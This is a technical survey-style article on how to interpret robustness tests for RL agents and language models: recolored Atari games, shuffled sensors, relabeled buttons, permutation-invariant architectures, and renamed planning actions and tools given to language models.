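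Kansky and colleagues built a version of Breakout in which recoloring the bricks would change the value of a state, because players earn a point for hitting a brick in any of six colors and lose a point for hitting one in either of two others. Mirroring a picture also violates the condition, because the agent's actions should be mirrored with it (equivariance), while the penalty trains the agent to respond to both pictures in the same way (invariance).

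Any alteration that would mislead an agent in training will also produce false alarms in testing if the tester expects the agent's behavior to stay the same.

### Does a failure after recoloring prove memorization?

PPO's score in River Raid fell from 16,186 to 368 after the game's colors were changed. That was worse than a random player, which scored about 1,476 in the recolored game. The trained agent may have memorized the original screens, but other explanations also fit the drop.

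Recoloring or redrawing a game may also change its rules. A tester can check by replaying the same recorded button presses in both versions with the same random seed. If only the picture differs, the rewards must be identical at every step. A random player's scores provide a rougher check. In River Raid, the random player scored 1,534 before the recoloring and 1,476 after it, which is consistent with unchanged rules. In Asterix, where HackAtari replaces the main character with Obelix, the random player's score rose from 219 to 2,063. The scoring evidently changed, so comparing raw scores between those two versions means little.

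The recoloring may also have hidden information from the agents in these experiments, because they received gray images of 84 by 84 pixels, in which red and green objects can end up the same shade. People played Breakout at least as well as before with a red paddle and ball, but they presumably saw the game in color, so their scores don't show that the gray images kept enough contrast. Training a new agent from scratch on the recolored version, with the same image processing, would test this. If that agent reaches the normal score, the images still contain enough information. Agents that receive extracted objects can't serve as this control, because the extraction may use details that the gray images lack. One such agent did almost as well in River Raid after the recoloring (7,638 against 7,948), which is further evidence that the rules were unchanged.

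A third possibility is that the new colors lie outside the range the agent trained on. A network trained only with a bright ball may not recognize a dark one as a ball. That is a failure to generalize, but the agent need not have memorized particular levels. To separate this from memorization, the tester can run the original agent on new levels in the original colors. If it does well, it hasn't merely memorized its training levels, and its failure with new colors must have another cause. The tester can then train a second agent on the original training levels with varied colors and test it in a color left out of training. If that agent succeeds, the narrow range of colors was the problem.

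An alternative that takes less work is to leave the agent unchanged and translate the new picture back into the old style before the agent sees it. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, studied automatic image translation as a way to overcome visual differences between Atari games. If the score recovers, the policy can still play the game, and it had failed only because the picture looked different.

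In Breakout, PPO scored 413 with every brick red, slightly more than normal, but only 4 with a red paddle and ball. This suggests that the failure had little to do with memorized screens, since the agent did not need the familiar wall of colored bricks. It seems to have tracked the ball and paddle, as a good player should, but recognized them by their shade. Alternatively, the new shade may have been too hard to see. Only training a new agent on the game with the red paddle and ball could settle which explanation is right.

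Memorization is a more plausible explanation for the lower score in *Ms. Pac-Man*, because the variation changed the maze but not the player's task. PPO's score fell from 7,225 to 357, not far above a random player's 202. People's scores also fell, from 997 to 674, perhaps because they were tired or had grown used to one route. The new maze may also be harder. Training an agent on it from scratch would help test this, but that control is again missing.

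## Shuffled inputs and relabeled actions

Recoloring a game changes the values that an agent receives. A tester can also send the same values in a different order, or leave the observation alone and change what each button does. An agent that knows exactly what changed can do as well as before. Otherwise it has to find out during the game, which many agents have no way of doing.

### One network for every sensor

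Here x is a list of sensor readings, and x[s] is the same list rearranged into the order s. A function f is *permutation invariant* if f(x[s]) = f(x) for every s. A function h is *permutation equivariant* if h(x[s]) = h(x)[s] for every s. Summing the list is invariant, and doubling every number in it is equivariant. An agent that steers a cart should be invariant to the order of its sensors, because that order doesn't affect which push is right.

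Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built agents with this property. Each reading goes into its own copy of one small network. All the copies share the same weights, so none of them can specialize in the pole's angle, for example. The copy for sensor i gets that sensor's readings and the agent's previous action. From these it computes a vector kᵢ, which indicates what kind of signal the sensor seems to carry. The agent then combines the readings vᵢ through *attention*, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the inputs:

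mⱼ = Σ σ(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d) vᵢ, summed over all sensors i.

Here qⱼ is a vector of length d that doesn't depend on the observation, and σ bounds the weights. In the cart task there are 16 such vectors, so the rest of the network always receives 16 numbers, however many sensors there are. Shuffling the sensors only reorders the terms of each sum, so the total doesn't change.

The previous action helps each copy identify what its sensor measures. A walking robot's joint sensors have similar ranges and change in similar patterns, so their readings alone may not distinguish them. If the robot bends one knee and a reading changes immediately, that reading probably comes from that knee.

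### Shuffled carts, ants and screens

The first test was a harder version of CartPole, in which the agent has to swing the pole upright and then balance it near the center of the track. The agent receives five inputs: the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the speed at which the pole turns. Tang and Ha trained all agents with the inputs in a fixed order and tested them over 1,000 episodes. An ordinary two-layer network had an average score of 593 with the usual order and 38 with the inputs shuffled. Their own agent averaged 472 with the usual order and 471 with the inputs shuffled.

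Scores varied widely between episodes because the starting positions and speeds varied. The ordinary network's standard deviation was 433 with unshuffled inputs and 120 with shuffled ones, and the other agent's was 426 in both conditions. Over 1,000 episodes, an average of about 500 has a standard error of roughly 14 points, so chance variation between episodes doesn't explain the drop to 38 or the 121-point difference on the unshuffled task. Tang and Ha attribute their agent's lower score to the steps it needs at the start of each episode to interpret its inputs. It needs these steps even when the inputs aren't shuffled.

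The agent also coped with five added inputs of pure noise, averaging 461. An ordinary network was trained on ten inputs, with each reading supplied twice, and its score fell from 593 to 137 when noise replaced the duplicates. In a simulation of a four-legged walker with 28 inputs, shuffling the inputs reduced an ordinary network's score from 2,700 to 232, while an agent with the attention layer still scored 2,576.

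For games with a screen, Tang and Ha cut the picture into patches of 6 by 6 pixels and shuffled them, which would make the game very hard for a person to play. Their Pong agent, which learned by imitating an existing player, consistently reached the perfect score of 21 with its 196 patches in random order. In *Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ha and Tang add that an agent trained on a random 30 percent of the patches played well against the built-in opponent. When given all the patches, still shuffled, it won every game without further training.

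In CarRacing, where the agent drives around a track seen from above, the shuffle-proof agent averaged 801 in the normal game, compared with 901 for the agent on which its design was based. But when the researchers replaced the green background with four other pictures, the shuffle-proof agent averaged between 171 and 661, while the original agent averaged below zero on all of them. The equation f(x[s]) = f(x) doesn't imply anything about backgrounds, so this advantage is an experimental finding. NetRand, a method designed for such visual changes, can also improve performance on new backgrounds. The original agent combined with NetRand scored 885 in the normal game, beat the shuffle-proof agent on one background (709 against 503) and nearly matched it on another.

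In all these tests, the input order stayed the same throughout each episode. Tang and Ha also reshuffled the inputs during play, and the effects varied widely between tasks.

| Task | One order per episode | New order every 500 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 472 | 407 | 242 | 107 |
| Four-legged walker | 2,576 | 2,548 | 2,406 | 2,053 |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | −10 | −20 |
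| CarRacing | 801 | 805 | 768 | 732 |

In the cart task, each copy of the network keeps a memory of its sensor's past readings. After a reshuffle, the copy receives readings from a different sensor and has to rebuild that memory. The invariance is exact only while the order stays fixed, so reshuffling during an episode also measures how quickly the agent recovers.

### What the ordinary network's failure shows

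Suppose a network has learned to push the cart by 3 × (first input) + (second input), where the first input is the pole's angle and the second is its speed. With an angle of 0.1 and a speed of −0.2, the push is 0.1, to the right. If the tester swaps the inputs, the same rule gives 3 × (−0.2) + 0.1 = −0.5, a hard push to the left. The rule may balance poles very well with the inputs in their original order, but it applies its weights by position, so after the swap it multiplies the speed by 3 instead of the angle.

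Depending on the order of inputs is a different fault from memorizing levels. The ordinary network in Tang and Ha's experiment handled widely varying starting states when its inputs were in the usual order, so it wasn't replaying a stored routine. If the experimenter restored the old order of the readings before they reached the network, it would score 593 again. A shuffle test also doesn't detect memorized levels. An agent that has memorized ten mazes from lists of their objects could recognize each maze just as well with its list in another order, if the agent's design ignores order.

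A low score on this test shows only that the agent depends on the order of its inputs, so the fall to 38 doesn't mean it failed to learn the task. Five inputs can come in 120 orders, and a network with no memory can't track how each input changes over time to work out which order it is getting.

### Passing by design

An agent designed so that shuffling its inputs doesn't change its actions will pass a shuffling test even with random weights, just as a fully mirror-symmetric network passes a mirror test. Passing the test is evidence only about the design, so the agent's ability to do the task has to be judged from its score.

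The design can also be very simple. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, point out that invariance requires only that no trained weight belong to a particular position in the input. They replaced attention with a plain average over identical networks, one per input. On the standard CartPole task, with a new random input order in each episode, their agent averaged 485 out of a possible 500, while an ordinary network with memory averaged 173. With a reshuffle every five steps, their agent still averaged 482.

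One variant had no memory and averaged 496, although training often failed to produce a working agent of this kind. Such an agent can't have worked out which of the four numbers was the pole's angle, because it can't store what it learns. It must have used a rule that treats the numbers as an unordered set, which is evidently good enough for this task. Someone watching it balance a pole with shuffled sensors could easily but wrongly conclude that it had worked out which sensor was which.

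Recent work on Atari games shows that passing one test can be a poor guide to the rest of an agent's play. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a list of the objects on the screen with their types, positions and velocities. When the researchers shuffled the list, an ordinary network lost at least 85 percent of its score. A transformer, which combines the objects through attention, lost almost nothing. But on the unaltered games the transformer scored lower than the ordinary network, 0.54 against 0.62, on a scale where 0 is a random player's score and 1 is a human's. It also lost 50 percent of its score when the researchers shifted the whole scene slightly across the screen, and 30 percent on HackAtari's altered games.

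Those losses nearly disappeared when the researchers gave positions relative to the player's character instead of the corner of the screen. The transformer's score on the unaltered games rose to 1.10, and it lost only about 1 percent when the scene moved and 4 percent on the altered games. The choice of reference object made a large difference in a game of tag, where agents that measured positions from themselves caught 22.4 targets per episode and agents that measured from a fixed landmark caught 1.4. Both versions are exactly invariant to shuffling the list and to moving the whole scene, so neither test would detect this difference.

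### Swapped buttons in the corridor

Shuffled actions are harder for an agent to handle than shuffled inputs. Tang and Ha's agents can't handle shuffled actions, and the researchers explain that an agent would need feedback from the environment, including rewards, to learn what each action now does.

The three-cell corridor is small enough that we can calculate the lost return. The agent starts in cell 1 and earns a reward of 1 for entering cell 3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Before each episode, a coin toss determines whether the "left" and "right" buttons are swapped. The agent sees only the number of its current cell. The table gives the expected return of several agents.

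| Agent | Normal buttons | Swapped buttons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses "right" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Presses "right" 80 percent of the time | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Presses either button at random | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Presses "right", switches after a bump | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| Knows which buttons it has | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

No deterministic agent without memory can beat 0.45. If it presses "right" in cell 1 and the buttons are swapped, it bumps into the wall, observes cell 1 again and presses "right" again, forever. An agent that tosses a coin at every step does better because it eventually leaves the wall. An agent that remembers its last move can do better still. If it presses "right" and the cell number stays the same, it can detect that the buttons are swapped. It then needs two more moves, so it gets the reward on the third move, worth 0.9² = 0.81.

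An agent that doesn't know the mapping can't score above 0.855, however capable it is, because its first press is wrong half the time and a wrong press wastes a move. The 0.045 between that score and 0.90 comes from not being told the mapping. A tester who reports the drop from 0.90 on normal buttons to 0.81 on swapped ones as a defect is faulting the agent for lacking information it was never given.

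The loss from lacking a memory can be much larger than in the corridor. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a game with two hidden states that look identical and two buttons, A and B. A is correct in one state and B in the other. A correct press earns R and moves the game to the other state, while a wrong press loses R and changes nothing. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who could see the state would collect a discounted total of 10. An agent that always presses the same button gets at best 1 on the first press and −1 on every later press, for a total of −8. Random pressing gives 0 on average, and alternating between A and B gives at least 8. Raising R increases all these differences without limit.

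Standard training methods look for a single best action in each state, which produces the least adaptable kind of agent. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category, losing a point for each wrong guess until it is right. On new pictures, a DQN agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two modified versions made the same first guess, but after a mistake one guessed at random and the other moved on to its next most likely answer. Both did better than the DQN agent on new pictures, although all three had done equally well in training.

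Finding the right button takes longer when there are more buttons. If an agent needs one particular button out of n and a press reveals only what that button does, it needs an average of (n + 1)/2 presses when it tries the buttons one after another and n when it presses at random. For the 15 buttons of the Procgen games, these averages are 8 and 15.

### Giving an agent the mapping

Relabeling can therefore test two different things. If the agent is given the new mapping, the test measures whether it can use it. If not, the test measures how fast the agent adapts, and the fair standard is the best score a player could get without being given the mapping.

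The informed version of the test can hardly be run on an agent like DQN, which receives no descriptions of its buttons. An experimenter could translate its button presses before they reach the game, but then the agent would be playing the original game, and the test wouldn't show how it handles relabeling. A meaningful test requires an agent that received descriptions of its actions during training.

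An agent that isn't told how its inputs and actions have been rearranged needs memory, feedback and enough time to work it out. Pedersen and Risi extended their CartPole agent so that identical networks, each with its own memory, produced its outputs as well as processing its inputs. The agent balanced the pole well with both inputs and actions in random order, as long as the order stayed fixed for the whole episode. It failed more often when the order changed more frequently, which the researchers expected because the first action after each change is effectively random. One such action is enough to reveal the whole mapping when there are only two opposite actions, but an agent with many actions might have to act blindly for a long time before it could use what it had learned.

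### Learning rules without favorite buttons

In *meta-reinforcement learning*, researchers train an agent to be a good learner. The agent trains over many short lifetimes in varied environments and receives its own past actions and rewards as inputs. Its weights are fixed within a lifetime, so it has to store anything it learns there in its memory.

Such an agent can end up not learning at all. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a slot machine with two arms, the first of which pays much better in every training environment. An ordinary network with memory will learn to pull the first arm immediately and ignore the rewards. This is the best strategy in those environments, but it does very badly in any environment where the second arm is better.

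Their remedy, SymLA, prevents the learning rule from having a built-in bias toward any button. It replaces each weight in an ordinary network layer with a tiny recurrent network, which has its own memory. The tiny networks all share the same trained parameters, exchange messages in both directions, and receive the latest reward. Because only what has happened since the lifetime began distinguishes one button from another, relabeling the buttons cannot change how well the agent learns on average. The design also works with any number of buttons, since the experimenter can add more copies of the tiny network.

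Kirsch and colleagues tested this on slot machines whose arms pay out with unknown probabilities. They measured *regret*, here the expected reward lost over 100 pulls compared with always pulling the best arm. SymLA agents trained on 8 arms had a regret of 17 on machines with 12 arms, the same as agents trained on 12. Pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 42. Agents trained on only two arms generalized worse, apparently because the two-armed problem has a special solution that doesn't work with more arms.

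They also trained agents on the standard versions of CartPole and two other control tasks, then shuffled both the observations and the actions. SymLA did as well as before, learning within its lifetime what each input and action corresponded to. The ordinary network with memory did about as well as SymLA on the unshuffled tasks but failed on the shuffled ones.

Another experiment shows a drawback of this flexibility. In a small grid world, an agent gained 1 point for touching a heart and lost 1 for touching a trap. The ordinary network went straight for the hearts from the first episode, while SymLA started with a score near zero and had to learn in each lifetime which object was good. When the rewards were swapped, the ordinary network kept collecting hearts and lost points, but SymLA learned the new rule as it had learned the old one. Which agent is better therefore depends on how likely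 the rewards are to be swapped.

These results come from small environments, with three training runs per condition. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), early agents trained in this general way generalized only to a limited extent beyond their training environments, and it is still unclear why more recent ones do better.

### Actions with random names

Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, started from Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on records of another program learning many tasks from scratch. The transformer predicts the program's next action from the long history before it, so it learns to imitate the program's improvement as well as its actions. On a new task, the transformer improves as its own history grows, although its weights don't change. But the transformer has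 one output per action and learns what each output means, much like DQN.

The new version, Headless-AD, removes those outputs. At every training step, each action gets a new random vector as its name. The model receives a list of the available names, followed by a history that uses them. It then produces a vector, and the agent takes an action whose name is similar to that vector. Because the names keep changing, the model can learn what an action does only from the history.

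The researchers tested this in Darkroom, a grid with a hidden goal where the agent sees only its own coordinates. Each action is a sequence of three moves, and each move is up, down, left, right or staying put, so there are 5³ = 125 actions. The models trained on 50 of them. Algorithm Distillation did well with those 50 in their original order, but noticeably worse when the researchers reordered them or substituted 50 unfamiliar ones. It couldn't accept a larger set without retraining. Headless-AD kept its performance on reordered, unfamiliar and larger sets, with an average success rate of 87 percent.

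Some of the unfamiliar actions were not very new, because different sequences of moves, such as up then left and left then up, can end in the same cell. Sinii and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which the training actions moved the agent 0, 1 or 3 cells and the test actions moved it 2. Performance dropped slightly but stayed far above chance.

Headless-AD trained on slot machines with 4 to 20 arms and then played machines with up to 50. On a scale where random play scores 0 and Thompson sampling, the standard method that produced its training records, scores 1, it scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. Without the list of available names, it scored 0.55 with 50 arms, presumably because it could not deliberately choose an arm it had not yet tried.

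A simpler remedy would be to keep the old design and shuffle the actions during training. Sinii and colleagues tried this with Algorithm Distillation, and its score on reordered actions went down slightly. They conclude that the design has to guarantee that the order of actions doesn't matter. This is plausible, because fifty actions have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, and Pedersen and Risi argue that training on some orders of a list helps little with others. But the conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from one environment, and Sinii and colleagues mention that Algorithm Distillation is particularly sensitive to its settings. Headless-AD also depends on random relabeling during training, since it gives actions random names, so the experiment doesn't show that design alone is enough.

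An agent that learns what its actions do by trying them will sometimes try a harmful one, and Sinii and colleagues warn of this risk for any practical use. In the corridor, a wrong press wastes one move. But where an action can't be undone, an agent may be right to refuse to experiment, and it would score lower on a test of adaptation for refusing.

### Hidden changes that leave nothing to find out

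A test can change the rules at random and hide the change without requiring the agent to discover anything. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) uses *predictive headroom* to measure how much there is to discover. Predictive headroom is how much knowing the hidden setting improves predictions of the next state, on average, when the current state and action are already known. The unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats of information.

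In one of their environments, an agent moves around an empty grid in a hidden wind that pushes it a random amount in a random direction. Knowing the wind improves prediction of the agent's next position by 0.871 nats, averaged evenly over all interior positions and actions. At the positions that a randomly moving agent actually visits, the figure is 0.620, partly because walls block the wind. It falls to 0.077 after accounting for what the agent's position already reveals about the wind, since an agent in a strong east wind is usually near the east wall. An agent with no memory could therefore predict its next position nearly as well as one that had worked out the wind. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps removed most of this information and raised the figure to 0.723.

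In another environment, the agent's actions failed with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9. The headroom was low there too, this time because knowing the failure rate was worth only 0.062 nats to begin with. The rate is a weak predictor of whether the next action will fail.

Smirnov and colleagues measured prediction under random actions and did not train any agents, so their figures don't show how a trained agent would score. But both problems can affect a relabeling test. Swapping "up" and "down" in a corridor that runs from left to right doesn't affect the task, so every agent will pass. If a game shows a different background whenever the buttons are swapped, an agent can learn in training to infer the mapping from the background, and its score won't show whether it can find out what a button does by pressing it.

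## Renamed actions and tools given to language models

In the three-cell corridor, an agent that has to find out which button is which wastes a move half the time. If the buttons are labeled "left" and "right", a language model can avoid this by reading the labels. Replacing them with "A" and "B" removes that advantage without changing the task. Swapping "left" and "right" is worse, because an agent that trusts the labels always bumps into the wall first.

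For a language model, a name is evidence about what an action does. Renaming preserves the structure of the task but can remove or falsify that evidence, so a lower score has at least three possible explanations:

- *Memorized names*: the model learned the old names in training and still uses or expects them.
- *Lost information*: the old names told the model something that nothing else in its input does.
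- *Extra effort*: the information is all still there, but the model has to reason for longer to use it.

### Blocksworld under other names

Planning problems are the clearest example because their rules are complete. Researchers usually write them in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists each action's required conditions and effects. In *Blocksworld*, a robot hand rearranges blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The action stack(x, y) requires that the hand holds x and that nothing lies on y. Afterwards, x is on y and the hand is empty. If a tester consistently replaces every name with a random string, the definition still determines which plans work. The original names only repeated what the rules specify, so if a model scores lower on the renamed problem, lost information can't be the reason.

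Valmeekam and colleagues introduced the best-known disguise, Mystery Blocksworld, in 2023. It renames actions and relations with ordinary words instead of random strings, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block on top of another "craves" it. In their 2024 tests, ordinary chat models solved almost none of the disguised problems, while models trained to reason at length solved 20 to 30 percent.

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison on 300 four-block puzzles. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92 to 18 percent. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, fell from 96 to 35 percent, and the average length of its reasoning grew from about 3,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 16,200.

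They also disguised the same puzzles with 14 other sets of words. QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent, depending on the set. It did worst with words that suggest reversible operations, such as "open" and "close", or that all belong to one subject, such as gardening. Incoherent mixtures were easier. The wide range suggests that misleading words do harm beyond the loss of familiar names, much as the swapped labels do in the corridor. Losing the familiar names alone should have lowered accuracy about equally for every set.

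The researchers then recorded the internal vectors that QwQ-32B produced for each action name every 200 tokens. As the reasoning went on, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike, leveling off at around 7,000 tokens. Inserting vectors from late in the reasoning at an early stage raised accuracy from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent. The model therefore seems to work out what the words mean in the puzzle as it reasons, which takes a lot of text. This supports the extra-effort explanation for part of the drop, though most of the drop remained after the vectors were inserted.

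### Random strings in eight planning domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, updated in May 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a delivery problem, Transport. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps.

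Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all names of actions, properties and objects with random strings. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
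| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

A classical planner searches through possible states and treats names as arbitrary symbols, so renaming does not affect it. The planner therefore serves as a control. The renamed tasks are as hard as the originals, so any drop in a language model's performance comes from how the model reads them.

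GPT-4.1's score fell to zero without familiar names, but the model had solved only 20 tasks with them, and a moderate handicap can eliminate a score that low. The model still solved 18 percent of the easier puzzles in Mystery Blocksworld, so the zero doesn't show a total inability to plan without familiar names.

Small changes in the table may be partly due to chance. In one domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 tasks with random names and 31 with the original names, and Gemini 3 Pro gained four tasks in Blocksworld. Random strings are unlikely to have made these tasks easier, so results probably vary from run to run. This makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks hard to interpret, but the losses of 53 for GPT-5 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1 are too large and too consistent across domains to dismiss as chance.

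Gemini 3.1 Pro also used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the tasks it failed.

### Tasks that models recognize in disguise

A model can also pass a renaming test by recognizing the original domain despite the new names. Corrêa and colleagues found in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning that the model consistently recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone. It identified Sokoban, for example, from a grid in which something pushes something else, although every name was a random string. It never identified the other four.

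If a model recognizes Blocksworld despite the renaming, the test is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. The model can translate the strings back and apply a strategy it knows, such as unstacking every block onto the table and rebuilding from there. New tasks keep it from recalling a finished plan, but it can still recall a strategy for the domain. Recognizing a task is a real ability, though, and someone who wants the work done may not care how the model managed it.

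In the domains it didn't recognize, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved with the original names (4, 1, 1 and 1 by domain). Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recognition can't account for its success. Their results in the recognized domains support this, since the model lost 7 of 104 tasks there. Recognition gave no visible advantage, though the model might have lost more tasks in those domains without it. Also, the model's written reasoning may not show everything it recognized.

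Of the 15 disguises, QwQ-32B recognized only the one made of random strings. Its output identified the task as Blocksworld, mapped the strings to the standard actions and used about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data. That is plausible, but Gemini's recognition of Sokoban suggests that a model can identify a task from its structure alone. Random strings also have no everyday meaning to distract the model from that structure. A tester who chooses random strings to hide the task as fully as possible may therefore hide it less well than ordinary words would.

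### Limits on the length of reasoning

If renaming mainly increases the reasoning a model needs, a higher limit on reasoning tokens should restore some of its score. *EvoPlan* (2026), which presents a robot planner built around a language model, provides some evidence of this. In its Blocksworld tests, the model proposes a plan and repairs it after errors. With Qwen3-32B, misleading names were the hardest variant and made the reasoning longer. The researchers had to raise the limit on reasoning per call to exceed the 70 percent success rate of an earlier system. The larger gpt-oss-120b reached that level with a lower limit. They conclude that the amount of reasoning per call limited performance more than the number of repair attempts did.

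A tight limit can therefore make renaming look more damaging than it is. This may have happened in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), which tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, on the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, with a larger share of the names replaced by meaningless ones each time.

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved (of 40) | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
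|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model never refused a task. Its additional failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. Forty tasks are too few to detect small differences between neighboring levels, but the overall decline is fairly convincing because the tasks were the same at every level.

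Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to how interpretable the vocabulary is. Only the names changed, so the experiment does show that they caused the decline, but it doesn't show how. The model could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer. In the four-block puzzles, a smaller model from the same family averaged 353 tokens with normal names and 1,479 with misleading ones, so some of the larger model's answers may have been cut off. A plan also counted as a failure if the model reverted to one of the original names. Counting these cases separately would help show how much of the decline comes from memorized names.

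### Tools called func_1, func_2 and so on

Software tools rarely come with definitions as complete as PDDL's. A tool usually has a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters, and the description may be vague or missing. In that case, renaming the tool may well remove information about what it does.

In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) built three sets of tools for answering questions about the same 11 databases. The first has seven general tools, such as `filter_data` and `sort_data`, which the agent has to combine. The second adds a separate tool for each comparison and each column of data. The third has over 1,200 specialized tools, each with its own description, and any question needs only one.

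One study tested agents built on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, with three sets of tools, one of them specialized. It then replaced every tool name with "func_" and a number, made the parameter names equally uninformative, and ran the agents again. Performance dropped by only about 3 percent with the specialized tools but fell almost to zero with the other two sets.

The researchers' explanation is that the specialized tools' rich descriptions made up for the missing names, while the more generic tools' descriptions were harder to interpret. This fits the lost-information explanation well. The agents did almost as well without familiar names when the descriptions were good, which also counts against the idea that they depend on such names in general.

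However, the sets are hard to compare directly. With the original names, the agents completed only 5 to 17 percent of tasks with the two generic sets, compared with 32 to 50 percent with the specialized tools, so their scores on the generic sets could not fall much, like GPT-4.1's in the planning tests. Questions in the generic sets also need nearly three calls on average, so mistakes accumulate. If renaming reduced the chance of a correct call from 90 to 70 percent, the success rate would fall by 20 percentage points on a one-call task, but from 73 to 34 percent on a three-call task. Poor descriptions probably account for much of the failure, but a fair test would vary the descriptions while keeping the tasks the same.

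### When the right tool loses its familiar name

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They took about 1,000 requests from two public collections. Each request came with a list of up to ten tools, one of which was correct. In one version of the test, they changed only the correct tool's name. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch` but kept the description "Send an email to a recipient". Other versions reworded the description or added tools with similar names. The table gives the percentage of requests for which a model picked a wrong or nonexistent tool.

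| Model | Original list | Correct tool renamed | Description reworded | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 19.6 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 31.4 | 14.6 | 20.3 |

Renaming one tool multiplied the error rate by about four or five, even though its description stayed the same. The models tested answered without extended reasoning, so these figures may overstate the problem for agents that reason before each tool call.

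To find out whether the models had their own habits in naming tools, Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and asked six open-weight models to produce a call anyway, ten times per request. On average, 61 to 78 percent of a model's answers to a request used the same tool name. The researchers then restored the list in two versions, one giving the correct tool the model's preferred name and the other giving it a different name and a reworded description. Errors were rare with the preferred name, however strong the habit was, but with the other name they became steadily more common as the habit got stronger.

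This is the most direct evidence here that models have memorized names, since lost information alone would not obviously explain why the damage depends on a model's habits. But a model could have a strong habit without having seen the test collections, because anyone naming a tool for booking flights might call it `book_flight`.

Renaming only the correct tool can also bias the choice toward the wrong ones. One request asks for the euro-dollar exchange rate on a past date. The correct tool, `currency_conversion.get_rate`, becomes `fx_historical_lookup`, but the list still contains `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`. A model that matches words in the request to words in the tool names will now choose the wrong tool, even if it has memorized nothing. To avoid this bias, a tester should rename every tool in the list.

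To reduce these errors, the researchers trained a small detector to recognize, from a model's internal state, when its habits conflict with the tool list. When the detector fires, the program increases the attention that the model gives to the listed names and descriptions. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's error rate after renaming from 50.4 to 8.6 percent, close to its 7.5 percent with the original names, and cut Qwen-3.5-9B's from 47.5 to 7.1 percent. The descriptions must have been sufficient for most requests, but the models had not been using them properly. Because the intervention adds no information to the prompt and no reasoning steps, neither lost information nor a shortage of reasoning can explain most of the errors of these two small models, though larger models may differ.

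### New names for fine-tuned agents

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, can create new habits. In *EO-Gym*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to answer questions about satellite images. The model had access to 35 tools, including ones that find earlier images of a place or switch from ordinary photographs to radar. After training on 7,642 recorded examples, the model answered 65 percent of test questions correctly on a single attempt, up from 42 percent.

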